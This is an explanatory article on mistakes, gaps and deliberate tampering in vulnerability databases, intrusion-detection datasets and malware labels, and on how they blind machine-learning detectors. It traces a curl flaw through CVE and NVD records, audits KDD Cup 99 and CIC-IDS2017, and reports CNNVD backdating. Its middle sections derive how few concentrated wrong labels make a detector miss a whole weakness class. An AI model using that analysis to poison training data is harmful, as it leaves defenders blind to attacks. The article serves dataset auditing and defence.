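# Errors and tampering in vulnerability databases and security benchmarks, and the blind spots they cause in AI detectors

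## How security records become training data, and how a class of weakness drops out

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, read its data or take control of it. Since 1999 the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has maintained a public list of these mistakes called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security. Each entry, or CVE record, has a unique number, so a vendor and a customer can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a second catalogue, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes the CVE records and adds details to some of them.

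System administrators use these catalogues to decide what to patch, and machine-learning researchers use them to train detectors. A detector here means any machine-learning system that flags vulnerable code, malware or attacks, whether a trained classifier or a language-model agent. A record often links to the code change that repaired the flaw, so a researcher can gather vulnerable functions from a few thousand such changes and use them as training data. Other kinds of detector are trained on collections of malware or recorded network attacks.

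All of these collections contain mistakes and gaps. A few wrong entries scattered at random do little harm, but if the errors are concentrated in one kind of weakness, a detector can miss nearly every instance of it while its overall score barely changes. Following a single flaw through the system shows how this happens.

### One flaw in curl, from report to record

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and a great many applications contain the library. On 11 August 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in its handling of cookies. The project's advisory, curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), describes the sequence. A site sets a cookie over an encrypted connection and marks it secure. The program then follows a redirect to the same host name over an unencrypted connection, where the site sets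 the cookie again with the path "/". The library ought to ignore this second cookie. Instead it reads memory beyond the end of the stored path, and either crashes or, depending on what happens to lie there, lets the insecure site overwrite the secure cookie. An attacker cannot control what lies there, and would need to run the unencrypted site or sit between it and the user. curl rated the severity Low.

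The project could assign the flaw a CVE number itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a CNA as an organisation with the authority to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. *How the CNA thing is working out* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer (daniel.haxx.se), counted 450 CNAs, up from 350 when curl joined early in 2024. So hundreds of organisations write the records that become training data, each about its own products.

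curl reserved the number CVE-2025-9086 on 16 August, released a repaired version on 10 September and published the record on 12 September. That record, the CVE Program's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), contains a description, links, the affected versions and a weakness type, CWE-125. The code comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of weakness types, where 125 stands for an out-of-bounds read. Outside bodies may add to a record too. On the day of publication the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attached a score of 7.5, "High", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The record now holds both that score and curl's own "Low". Such disagreements are not new. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, complained in his weekly letter *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2024 that CISA had scored another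 curl flaw 9.1, "Critical", after the project had called it Low, and Stenberg (2024) explained that CISA had taken over a scoring job the NVD used to do.

The NVD's copy of the record appeared about an hour after the original. The NVD is then supposed to enrich the record, which means adding details after publication. According to the NVD, an analyst reads the linked material, tags each link by kind, chooses a weakness type, and supplies a CVSS score if nobody else has. The analyst also lists the affected products in a standard naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which software can match against a list of installed products. A second analyst checks the result. The weakness type comes from CWE-1003, a subset of the CWE list, so analysts have to file a rarer type outside the subset under a broader one or under none.

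The NVD took 130 days to enrich its record of the curl flaw, CVE-2025-9086. The record's change history, copied on cvefeed.io as *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), shows that analysts added the CWE and CPE entries on 20 January 2026. Earlier that month, the weakness table on the NVD's *CVE-2025-9086 Detail* page was still empty, although curl's advisory had listed CWE-125 since September. Many records now wait longer, because NIST (2026) announced in April that it would enrich only prioritised records and leave its backlog unscheduled.

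By then a Debian developer had also found an error in curl's first advisory, which listed every version from 7.31.0 to 8.15.0 as affected by the flaw. On 4 January 2026, Debian, which packages curl for its Linux distribution, updated the old version in Debian 11, and *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4432-1* (Melara, 2026) announced the update as a fix for the flaw. Meanwhile, the developer had tried to reproduce the flaw in version 7.88.1 and failed. He then ran a bisection, which tests versions from the project's history and halves the suspect range each time, and it led to a much later code change than the one in the advisory. Henrique (2026) reported this to the curl mailing list in *CVE-2025-9086 introduced later than originally assessed?*, adding that a failed reproduction does not prove the flaw absent. Stenberg (2026), replying under the same title a day later, agreed that the flaw began with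 version 8.13.0. He wrote that the mistake was his and that he had been "sloppy" and had gone through the file's history by hand.

The correction reached only some copies, even though curl is a well-run project and its maintainer answered within a day. The machine-readable advisory, curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), now starts the affected range at 8.13.0, and so does the NVD entry. But the NVD analysts also listed Debian 11 as affected, probably because of the January update, and the copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre (CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-9086* (2025)) still listed it in June 2026. Debian's tracker page, *CVE-2025-9086*, marks versions 11 and 12 as not affected, because the vulnerable code was introduced later. The NVD entry also links to a copy of the advisory that Openwall (2025) archived from a security mailing list, which still has the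 old range.

### From repair to label

The repair itself is short. The fixing commit (the code change that repairs a vulnerability) survives in a Linux distribution's package as Stenberg (2025), in *File curl-CVE-2025-9086.patch of Package curl.43132*. It changes one file, lib/cookie.c, with six lines added and five removed, in two functions:

- `sanitize_cookie_path` removes a trailing slash from a path. The old version did so even when the slash was the whole path, and left an empty string. The new version does so only when the path is longer than one character.
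- `replace_existing` compares paths, and to do this it looks for a slash starting one character after the beginning of the stored path. With an empty string that position lies outside the memory set aside for it. The new version checks first that the path is not empty.

Dataset builders usually start by collecting the CVE records that link to a fixing commit, then fetch each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They label the old version of every changed function "vulnerable" and the new version "safe". If the dataset needs more safe code, they also label the functions that the commit left alone "safe". Finally, they copy the weakness type from the NVD. CVE-2025-9086 yields two vulnerable functions, two repaired ones and perhaps the rest of cookie.c, all of type CWE-125.

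Each step rests on an assumption, and several of these are doubtful in the curl case. `sanitize_cookie_path` contains the original mistake but never reads out of bounds. It only returns an empty string, and a reader who saw only that function could not tell that this was dangerous. `replace_existing` does the out-of-bounds read, but only because another function can pass it an empty path. Both functions are labelled vulnerable, though neither is a complete example of the weakness by itself. Before January 2026, a dataset builder who wanted more examples and took the same functions from every release in the listed affected range would have collected years of sound code as vulnerable. A builder who downloaded the NVD at Christmas 2025 would have found no weakness type for the curl flaw, so the functions would have been filed under "unknown" or left out of any dataset sorted by type.

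Guo and Bettaieb (2024), in *An investigation of Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets*, examined 54 datasets from 14 papers and found similar problems. Dataset builders generally take their labels from commit messages and NVD descriptions, both of which people write by hand. In one dataset, drawn from the image library libpng, a file named after CVE-2016-10087 is labeled "vulnerable" but contains the repaired code, because somebody took the version from after the fix instead of the one before it. Vulnerable code can also be labeled "safe", since in practice that label means only that nobody has reported a flaw yet. Any dataset built before CVE-2022-3341 was reported, for example, would count the affected function in the video library FFmpeg as safe.

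Some types of weakness were missing altogether. Guo and Bettaieb could identify the types in 18 of the datasets, which came from four papers. These datasets covered 28 types, but none included cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a command) or HTTP response splitting. Only one of the four papers had any SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. All four papers collected code in C, which is rarely used for web applications, and this explains part of the gap. Even so, a detector trained on that code has no examples of the missing types to learn from. Types that are present can also be rare. In one FFmpeg dataset, nine of the 15 types each made up less than 1% of the code.

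### Three uses, three faults

Researchers use this data to train and test detectors. In training, they adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. In testing, they run a finished detector on labelled functions and count how often its outputs match the labels. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 studies and found that most treat detection as classification, where the model has to reproduce a label. It found datasets used both for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for evaluation. Researchers often split one dataset into a part for each, so flaws in the dataset carry over to both parts.

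The last use of these records is lookup while the detector is running. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, has its own entry for the curl flaw, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025). The entry includes numerical fingerprints of `sanitize_cookie_path` and `replace_existing`, which a scanner can compare with other code. A language-model agent can query the same databases. Because lookup involves no training, errors and corrections in an entry both take effect immediately.

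The data can be wrong through error, omission or manipulation, and each leaves different traces. An error is a false statement made in good faith, such as the range starting at 7.31.0. Somebody can test it and show that it is false, as Henrique did. An omission leaves nothing to test. The missing CPE entry for curl did not look wrong to anyone, but until 20 January a tool that matched installed products against the NVD's CPE statements would have returned no result for this flaw. After that date, the same tool would have made an error by reporting the flaw on Debian 11, where it does not exist. Manipulation is a deliberate change to the data, and a careful manipulator will produce entries that look like ordinary good ones. It can affect the labels or code in a dataset, or the catalogue itself, where fabricated records about the database engine SQLite appeared in July 2026.

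A vulnerable function labeled "safe" has the same effect on a detector in training whether the label came from an analyst's mistake, an empty field or an attacker. But an attacker can deliberately concentrate the wrong labels in one class of weakness, which accidental errors may or may not do.

### Why the overall score does not show it

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 vulnerable functions, and the 100 that belong to one class are all mislabeled "safe". Suppose also that a detector trained on this collection finds 80% of the other 9,900, or 7,920, and none of the 100. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flags, is 79.2% overall (7,920 out of 10,000) but zero for that class.

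If the test collection has the same fault, the 100 functions do not count as vulnerable, so the score becomes 7,920 out of 9,900, or 80%. This overall score does not reveal the detector's systematic blind spot, a whole class with low recall. The test counts every function the detector missed in that class as a correct "safe".

The problem is worse when the faulty test is used to compare detectors, because it penalizes the better one. Suppose detector B finds 80% of every class, including 80 of the 100 functions, and both detectors also raise 2,000 false alarms on code that really is safe. The test counts B's 80 extra finds as false alarms, which lowers B's precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

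| | True recall | Recall on the faulty test | True precision | Precision on the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, blind to the class | 79.2% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Detector B, 80% on every class | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.2% |

B is better on both measures. But on the faulty test, the two have equal recall and A has higher precision, so a researcher would pick A, the blind detector.

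Correct labels in the test set alone would not help much, because the gap in overall recall would be only 0.8 of a percentage point. On a test set with 1,000 vulnerable functions, the standard error of an 80% recall is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Class recall, which is recall within one weakness type, would show the problem much more clearly. If a detector really found 80% of a class, the chance of its missing ten out of ten independent examples would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. Ten correctly labelled functions are therefore enough to show that a detector misses a class, provided they are counted separately. That requires the dataset to list a weakness type for each function, a detail that enrichment supplies late or not at all.

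### How much mislabelling it takes

In the example every function of the class had the wrong label. Less will do. Take functions from one class that share some set of features, and let p be the true probability that such a function is vulnerable. Suppose that a share r of the vulnerable ones, picked at random, carries the label "safe", and that no safe function carries the label "vulnerable". A function then gets the label "vulnerable" only if it is vulnerable, with probability p, and has escaped mislabelling, with probability 1 − r:

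P(label is "vulnerable") = (1 − r) × p

An ideal classifier, with unlimited data and enough flexibility to match the labels exactly, outputs this number instead of p, because it has only the labels to go by. With the usual cut-off it flags a function if the number exceeds one half, that is, if

p > 1 / (2(1 − r))

With clean labels, the classifier flags a case when p exceeds 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.625 at r = 0.2 and to about 0.83 at r = 0.4. At r = 0.5 it reaches 1, which no probability can exceed, so the classifier flags nothing in the class at that rate or above. If the features of the class are clear enough that p is always close to 1, recall barely changes until r nears 0.5, then drops to zero. If p varies, the classifier misses the doubtful cases first, and recall falls more gradually.

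A dataset's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of this danger. If the 100 wrong labels in the example were spread evenly over all 10,000 vulnerable functions, r would be 1% in every class, and the bar would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.505. The same 100 errors concentrated in one class of 100 functions make the detector miss that class. An attacker who could choose which labels to corrupt would need only 50 to do this.

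The curl functions show how p can be low to begin with. The two versions of `sanitize_cookie_path` differ in one condition and a comment. For a model too coarse to register the condition, the same features appear once as vulnerable and once as safe, so p is one half. That is exactly the cut-off, even with perfect labels, and any mislabelling lowers p below it.

A real detector may use a cut-off t other than one half, in which case the class disappears at r = 1 − t. A more sensitive detector, with a lower t, therefore loses the class at a higher r. Giving extra weight to examples labelled vulnerable during training has a similar effect. If each counts w times, the class disappears at r = w/(1 + w), or 0.8 when w = 4. Guo and Bettaieb recommend such weighting for a different reason: safe code outnumbers vulnerable code by as much as 325 to 1 in the datasets they examined.

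Errors in the other direction matter less than one might expect. If a share s of the safe functions is labeled "vulnerable", the classifier's output becomes (1 − r)p + s(1 − p). This is a weighted average of 1 − r and s, so as long as s is at most 0.5, the class still vanishes at r = 0.5. Such errors are common, judging by a finding Guo and Bettaieb cite that 20 to 71% of the vulnerability labels in four datasets were inaccurate. But there is so much more safe code that s can be small even when a large share of the "vulnerable" labels are false.

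The derivation also assumes, more doubtfully, that a model can tell the class apart from similar ones. Suppose instead that the model can't distinguish out-of-bounds reads from out-of-bounds writes, that the two are equally common, and that the writes are correctly labelled. The share of mislabelled functions in the combined group is then only r/2, so the model still detects reads even at r = 0.9, though with somewhat lower recall on both classes. A class that doesn't closely resemble any correctly labelled class lacks this protection. Wrong labels also don't usually fall at random within a class. They are more likely to affect a particular kind of function, such as those whose flaw only shows in combination with another function, and the model can miss that kind entirely while r for the whole class is still low.

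Real models also train on limited data, and a neural network can memorise wrong labels without learning a general rule from them. In a class with 30 examples, the point of collapse may come well before or after one half. The derivation fits least well when the detector is a large language model. Its earlier training included descriptions of SQL injection in textbooks and forum posts, so it may still recognise the weakness after fine-tuning, whatever the labels are. The threshold does not apply to a model that was never trained on the faulty labels, but the faulty test set would still count that model's correct finds in the mislabelled class as false alarms.

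## Labelling errors in network-intrusion and malware benchmarks, from 1998

Intrusion detection had the same problem long before anyone collected vulnerable code. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack, so its classes are kinds of attack, not kinds of weakness. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained and tested these systems on a few public traffic recordings, and the most popular of these turned out to have serious faults.

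### DARPA and KDD Cup 99

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems developed with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The test required knowing which connections were attacks. The laboratory could not use real traffic from Air Force bases for privacy reasons, so it generated artificial traffic meant to resemble it and added its own attacks. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called some of the methods questionable and objected that the laboratory had published little about how it validated the test data. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, summarise his more specific complaints, which were that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does, nobody had checked whether the recording software lost packets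 under heavy load, and the evaluation had no exact definition of an attack. Probing a network, for instance, is only suspicious above a certain number of attempts.

The simulation also left traces that distinguished some attacks from ordinary traffic. Every packet has a "time to live", a counter that each router lowers by one. Mahoney and Chan, whose analysis Tavallaee and colleagues describe, found the values 126 and 253 only in attack traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254. A detector could have caught attacks in the simulation by checking this one number, but that check would be no use on a real network.

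Most researchers went on to use KDD Cup 99, a version of the 1998 data prepared for a data-mining competition. It summarises each connection in 41 features, none of which depends on the traces that Mahoney and Chan found. But it contains many duplicate records, because flooding attacks send much the same traffic repeatedly and many of their connections have identical features. When Tavallaee and colleagues deleted the duplicates, attack records in the training file fell 93%, from 3.9 million to 262,178, while normal records fell only 16%. Attack records in the test file fell from 250,436 to 29,378.

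Duplicate records can distort a score even when every label is correct. Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, make up over 71% of the test file. A detector that recognised only these two and passed everything else as normal would flag at least 220,000 of the 250,436 attack records, giving it a recall of 88% and an accuracy above 90%. Yet it would miss every other kind of attack, including both categories of break-in, which are rare in the data: remote-to-local attacks, where an outsider gains access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks, where an ordinary user takes full control of one. Duplicates also do harm in training, because when the same flood appears thousands of times, learning to detect a few break-ins barely reduces the model's overall error.

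Many researchers cut both their training and test sets from the KDD training file. Because 78% of its records are repeats, copies of the same record end up in both sets, and a model can score well by memorising them. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard types of classifier three times each, with default settings, on small random samples of the training file. All 21 classifiers correctly classified 98% of the records in the full training file and 87% of those in the test file. That leaves only the last few per cent in which a new method can show an improvement. A single frequent record could also decide a comparison. The support vector machine scored only 65% on the original test file, largely because it got one such record wrong.

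Their replacement, NSL-KDD, removes duplicate records and then samples more heavily from the difficult ones. It keeps 585 of the 589 test records that at most five of the 21 classifiers got right, but only a sixth of those that all 21 got right. This makes differences between methods easier to see, but a score on NSL-KDD no longer estimates performance on any real mix of traffic. The sampling probably also concentrates any wrong labels in the original, since most classifiers' predictions won't match a wrong label. The traffic is still artificial and dates from 1998. FKIE-CAD, a German research group, advises in its dataset catalogue that NSL-KDD be used with reservations, if at all. Siddique, Akhtar and colleagues found in *KDD Cup 99 Data Sets* (2019) that the original was still in extensive use twenty years after its release.

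### What was wrong with CIC-IDS2017

Newer collections were meant to end this dependence. Researchers at the University of New Brunswick recorded one of them, CIC-IDS2017, over five days in July 2017. They included Ali Ghorbani, who had also worked on the KDD analysis. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page, the traffic was recorded at the network's main switch, covers a wide range of attacks and comes with a complete explanation of the labels. The dataset has about 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one of them benign. A flow is the exchange of packets between two machines over one connection, which a program called CICFlowMeter summarises in about 80 numbers.

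Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read that program's source code and inspected the recordings by hand. They found faults at several stages:

- **Cutting traffic into flows.** A connection under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, ends when both sides have sent a "FIN" packet. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the label of the original. These scraps made up 25.9% of the dataset, and about half of some attack classes.
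- **Direction.** A scrap that timed out could make the program swap source and destination in the next flow. The labels depended on who was the source, so some attacks ended up as benign.
- **Labelling.** The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and victim's addresses during the attack's time window, whatever it contained. Many such flows were failed or empty connections in which the attacker sent no data.
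- **The attack itself.** The tool behind the class DoS Hulk was meant to keep a web server's connections open. But it sent a header that asked the server to close them, so the attack did not work.

The auditors repaired the program and rebuilt the flows from the raw recordings. Then they moved attack flows that carried no data from the attacker into a new category, "attempted", which they counted as benign in their experiments. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each version of the data, holding back a quarter for testing.

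| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.99 |
| Web attack, password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.70, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| Web attack, cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.52, 1.00 | 0.11, 0.67 |
| Web attack, SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.00 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.96, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.83 |
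| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after. All the web attacks, Bot, Infiltration and Heartbleed (an attack with 11 flows) together make up only 0.15% of the original dataset, so a detector that missed every one of them would lose only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. The dataset's creators had published only totals for the whole test set, so nobody reading their results could have noticed such a failure.

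The relabelling was also small overall and large in a few classes. By the audit's own counts it removed 9,103 flows from the attack classes, about 2% of all attack flows. But it removed 96% of the cross-site scripting flows, 89% of the password guessing and two thirds of Bot. (The audit's table gives 447,362 "attempted" flows. That number is exactly the drop in benign flows from the repair of CICFlowMeter, so it looks like a slip.)

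The jump in Bot recall needs careful interpretation because the correction changed the test data as well as the training data. The corrected test no longer counts failed connections as Bot traffic, and these were hard to tell from ordinary traffic. Engelen and colleagues also measured which features the classifier relied on, which is more informative than the score. In the original data, it identified Bot traffic by the presence of "RST" packets, which reset a connection. It had learned to recognise infected machines failing to reach their controller, so it could well have missed a botnet whose connections succeeded. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of Bot traffic, so the classifier's near-perfect performance may be partly due to the new labelling rule.

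Whether a failed connection counts as an attack also depends on the detector. An administrator would want to know about hundreds of failed connections in a row, but the auditors argue for calling them benign because a detector that processes one flow at a time can't identify the sequence.

Relabelling cannot fix some faults. DoS Hulk still supplies 158,469 flows, over a third of all attack flows in the corrected version, and the random forest finds 99% of them, although the attack was ineffective. The corrected test set has only three SQL injection flows, and the classifier missed all three. A detector that catches 60% of such attacks would miss three independent ones about 6% of the time, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of a blind spot.

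### Later audits and continued use

Two more audits followed in 2022. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) examined the recorded traffic and found misordered packets, duplicated packets, and attacks without the correct label. Rebuilding the flows can't repair the packet errors unless someone cleans the recording first. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the larger successor. They reported undocumented errors in how the attacks were staged and in the features, documentation and labels of both datasets, and rebuilt both.

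Separately, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, wrote a replacement for CICFlowMeter and ran it on the 2017 recordings. Every algorithm they tried did better on the new version. That is encouraging, but higher scores alone don't prove that the labels are right, since KDD's duplicates also raised scores. Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022), in *Pillars of Sand*, warned that the traffic in common intrusion datasets often has so little variety that classifying it is trivial.

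Researchers have therefore had corrected versions for several years. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists repaired editions of both the 2017 and the 2018 set. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still counts CIC-IDS2017 among the most used benchmarks in the field, and starts from the corrected release. It then removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in the version by Engelen and colleagues. The denial-of-service flows shrink far less, so KDD's old problem of duplicate records remained in one large class after the repairs. The study excludes Infiltration and Heartbleed from all its experiments.

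When a paper names only "CIC-IDS2017", the data could be any of several versions, so it is hard to tell how many studies still use the uncorrected files. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts that different studies reported and found that they did not match. Some researchers had dropped classes altogether, which leaves their detectors' recall on those classes unknown.

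### Malware labels by majority, or by one vote

Builders of malware datasets can't label files by time window, and few have the staff to analyse thousands of programs by hand. They usually upload each file to VirusTotal, an online service that runs it through more than 70 antivirus engines and returns each engine's verdict. Because the engines often disagree, researchers pick a threshold t and call a file malicious if at least t engines flag it.

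Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method clearly, 50 set t at one, so a single engine's detection was enough to label a file malicious. This rule is fragile because false alarms accumulate across engines. If 65 engines each independently flagged 1% of clean files, 48% of clean files would be flagged by at least one engine. With t = 2 the figure falls to 14%, and with t = 5 it is below 0.1%.

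Real antivirus engines are not independent, though. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts on the same files were nearly or entirely identical, so five matching votes from one group may be little more evidence than a single vote.

Antivirus engines' verdicts also change over time. The researchers took 14,423 Windows programs that users had first submitted on 31 August 2018 and had VirusTotal rescan them daily for over a year. They counted 2.57 million changes in individual engines' verdicts. More than two thirds of these were glitches that reversed at the next scan, or belonged to a run of such reversals. About 67% of all changes coincided with an engine update. In another 15%, the verdict changed between consecutive scans by the same version of an engine, and the researchers had no good explanation.

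At t = 1, 41.6% of the files were labelled malicious on some days and benign on others. At t = 2, only 3.1% were. Labels became unstable again at very high thresholds, with 45% of files changing at t = 50. The sample overstates how common this is among ordinary files, because the researchers chose it so that about half the programs had at least one malicious verdict on the first day. Still, 104 of the 115 papers had used a single snapshot, and two teams that labelled the same files in different weeks could have given them different labels.

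A stable label can also be wrong. To check correctness, Zhu and colleagues disguised four known ransomware programs (which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) with two obfuscation tools, producing 120 new samples, and confirmed by hand that each still worked. They also disguised some harmless programs and compiled others without any disguise. With the undisguised harmless programs, a threshold between 2 and 15 engines worked well. But when a file counted as malicious only if all nine engines that earlier papers had considered reputable agreed, about half of the ransomware was labelled benign. In the previous section's simple model, a classifier stops flagging a class altogether at that mislabelling rate. The match is loose, because the samples come from only four originals and the engines surely don't miss at random. But the result shows that a rule that looks cautious can produce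 that much error even without the deliberate poisoning that researchers have since tried on malware classifiers.

Measuring per-class recall is even harder for malware, because it requires knowing each sample's family, and antivirus engines often use different names for the same family. *An Analysis of Android Malware* warns that tools that merge these names can silently add errors when the engines disagree. It cites an estimate that 23% of security research relied on antivirus results as ground truth for detection or family labels.

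Some engines, including well-regarded ones, made the opposite error and flagged many harmless but obfuscated programs as malware. When such programs were included, it was hard to reach 90% precision without losing half the recall. Legitimate companies use the same obfuscation tools as malware writers to protect their code. A model trained on these labels could learn to recognise the tools instead of the malware, and would then be likely to miss malware that doesn't use them.

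## Altered and inconsistent vulnerability databases, 2017–2021

In 2018, Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, reported that the operators of the official Chinese National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD) had deliberately changed publication dates in its records, unlike the accidental mislabelling in the traffic and malware collections. Soon afterwards, two academic teams published the first large audits of ordinary mistakes and disagreements in the NVD.

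### Backdated entries in China's national database

A state evaluation centre runs CNNVD, which lists many of the same vulnerabilities as the NVD. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (2017) identifies the centre as an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The database and the centre had the same address, floor and telephone numbers.

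Recorded Future examined 17,940 vulnerabilities that became public and entered both CNNVD and the NVD between September 2015 and September 2017. It counted the days from each vulnerability's first mention on the web, according to its own data, to its publication in each database. CNNVD took 13 days on average and the NVD took 33, apparently because CNNVD collected information from across the web while the NVD waited for submissions.

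The company then looked for outliers, which it defined as vulnerabilities that the NVD published within six days and CNNVD only after more than 28. Four weeks is about twice CNNVD's average and ten days longer than it needed for 90% of its entries, so holidays or staff shortages should not explain such a delay. The company found 268 outliers, or 1.5% of the total. CNNVD took 57 days to publish one of them, CVE-2017-0199, a Microsoft Office flaw that a suspected Chinese hacking group was already using. The longest delay was 236 days, for CVE-2016-10136, part of a backdoor in Android phone software that sent users' messages and contacts to servers in China.

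When Recorded Future returned to these two entries in February 2018, both had new "original" publication dates. Its report *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (2018) shows screenshots from before and after the changes. The date for CVE-2017-0199 had moved from 7 June to 13 April 2017, and the date for CVE-2016-10136 from 6 September to 13 January 2017, the day the NVD published it. The company then checked all 268 outliers and found that CNNVD had backdated 267 of them, by 57 days on average, to roughly match or precede the NVD's dates. It also found 75 newer outliers from the two months before its first report, 72 of which CNNVD had backdated.

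Recorded Future's explanation for these observations is that the ministry reviews serious vulnerabilities before CNNVD publishes them, delays those it might use for spying, and changed the dates to hide this. Some of the 2017 evidence for such a review is weak. Recorded Future noted that 43% of the outliers had a High severity score, compared with about a third of all vulnerabilities. But it counted a flaw as an outlier only if the NVD had published it quickly, and the NVD publishes severe flaws faster. Severe flaws would therefore be overrepresented among the outliers even if CNNVD treated every flaw alike.

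The company also found that the NVD was first to publish 31 of 32 vulnerabilities exploited by malware linked to Chinese state hackers, although CNNVD is first 43% of the time overall. But CNNVD published 30 of the 32 within six days. The NVD was also first for 11 of 13 vulnerabilities exploited by the Equation Group, which is linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A difference that large between the two sets of vulnerabilities would occur by chance about one time in five.

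Flaws that a vendor disclosed on the same day make a fairer comparison. CNNVD published two low-severity flaws from a Microsoft batch of April 2017 after 36 days and four higher-severity ones after 57. It published the low-severity flaws from a Cisco batch after 42 days and the rest after 148. This suggests that CNNVD handled severe flaws differently, but it doesn't explain why. CVE-2017-0199 was one of the four higher-severity Microsoft flaws, and CNNVD took no longer to publish it than the other three.

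The backdating adds to the case because somebody had to pick out the late entries to change them. Recorded Future saw concealment of the review as the only logical explanation. But an agency embarrassed by reports of its slowness might also have backdated the entries, or applied a rule that replaced very late dates with the NVD's. The company checked some entries that were not outliers and found no changes, but it did not say how many it checked or whether they included entries that both databases had published late. Those entries would show whether CNNVD had targeted the published definition of an outlier or late entries in general.

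The ministry did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to The Parallax's *China evaluates vulnerabilities for attacks before disclosure* (2018), and no public explanation from CNNVD is known. The evidence comes from a single company, Recorded Future. One of its report's two authors, Priscilla Moriuchi, had previously led the NSA's office for cyber threats from East Asia and the Pacific, according to The Register's *China ALTERED its public vuln database to conceal spy agency tinkering* (2018). However, Recorded Future published its method and the list of changed dates, so others could check them.

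All the documented changes were to dates. Recorded Future reported no changes to weakness types, severity scores or product lists, and no detector is known to have been misled.

### What a wrong date can do to a model

To test how a model will cope with future vulnerabilities, researchers can split the data by time, training the model on records from before a cut-off date and testing it on later ones. Suppose the cut-off is 30 June 2017 and the dates come from CNNVD. CVE-2016-10136 originally belonged in the test set, because CNNVD published it in September. The January date moves it into the training set, so the model learns from a record that no CNNVD user had at the cut-off. This can make the model look better than it would have been in practice. The effect would be small here, because if the 267 backdated entries were spread evenly over the two years, only about 21 would move from the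 test set to the training set at any given cut-off.

Other models predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, so that administrators can patch those first. Such a model might learn from the time between publication and the first known attack. For CVE-2017-0199, researchers reported attacks on 27 April 2017. CNNVD's original publication date was 41 days later, but its altered date was 14 days earlier.

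If Recorded Future's theory is right, a long delay at CNNVD is a warning that Chinese state hackers may use the flaw, so the delay could be a useful feature. The backdating removed this signal from nearly all the outliers but hardly changed the average. Taking 57 days off each of 267 entries out of 17,940 lowers the mean delay by only 0.85 days. When Recorded Future recalculated CNNVD's speed in 2018, over a period shifted by six months, it saw essentially no change. It noticed the backdating when it looked at individual entries again.

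The NVD has misleading dates too, though nothing suggests manipulation. In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) examined 107,200 records from a snapshot they date to 21 May 2018, although one of their tables includes entries from July 2018. The NVD's publication date is the day a record entered the database. To estimate when each flaw became public, the researchers wrote programs to collect dates from the web pages linked in the records, covering the 50 most common sites, which account for 85% of the links. They took the earliest date they found for each flaw. About 28% of the records had entered the NVD more than a week after that date.

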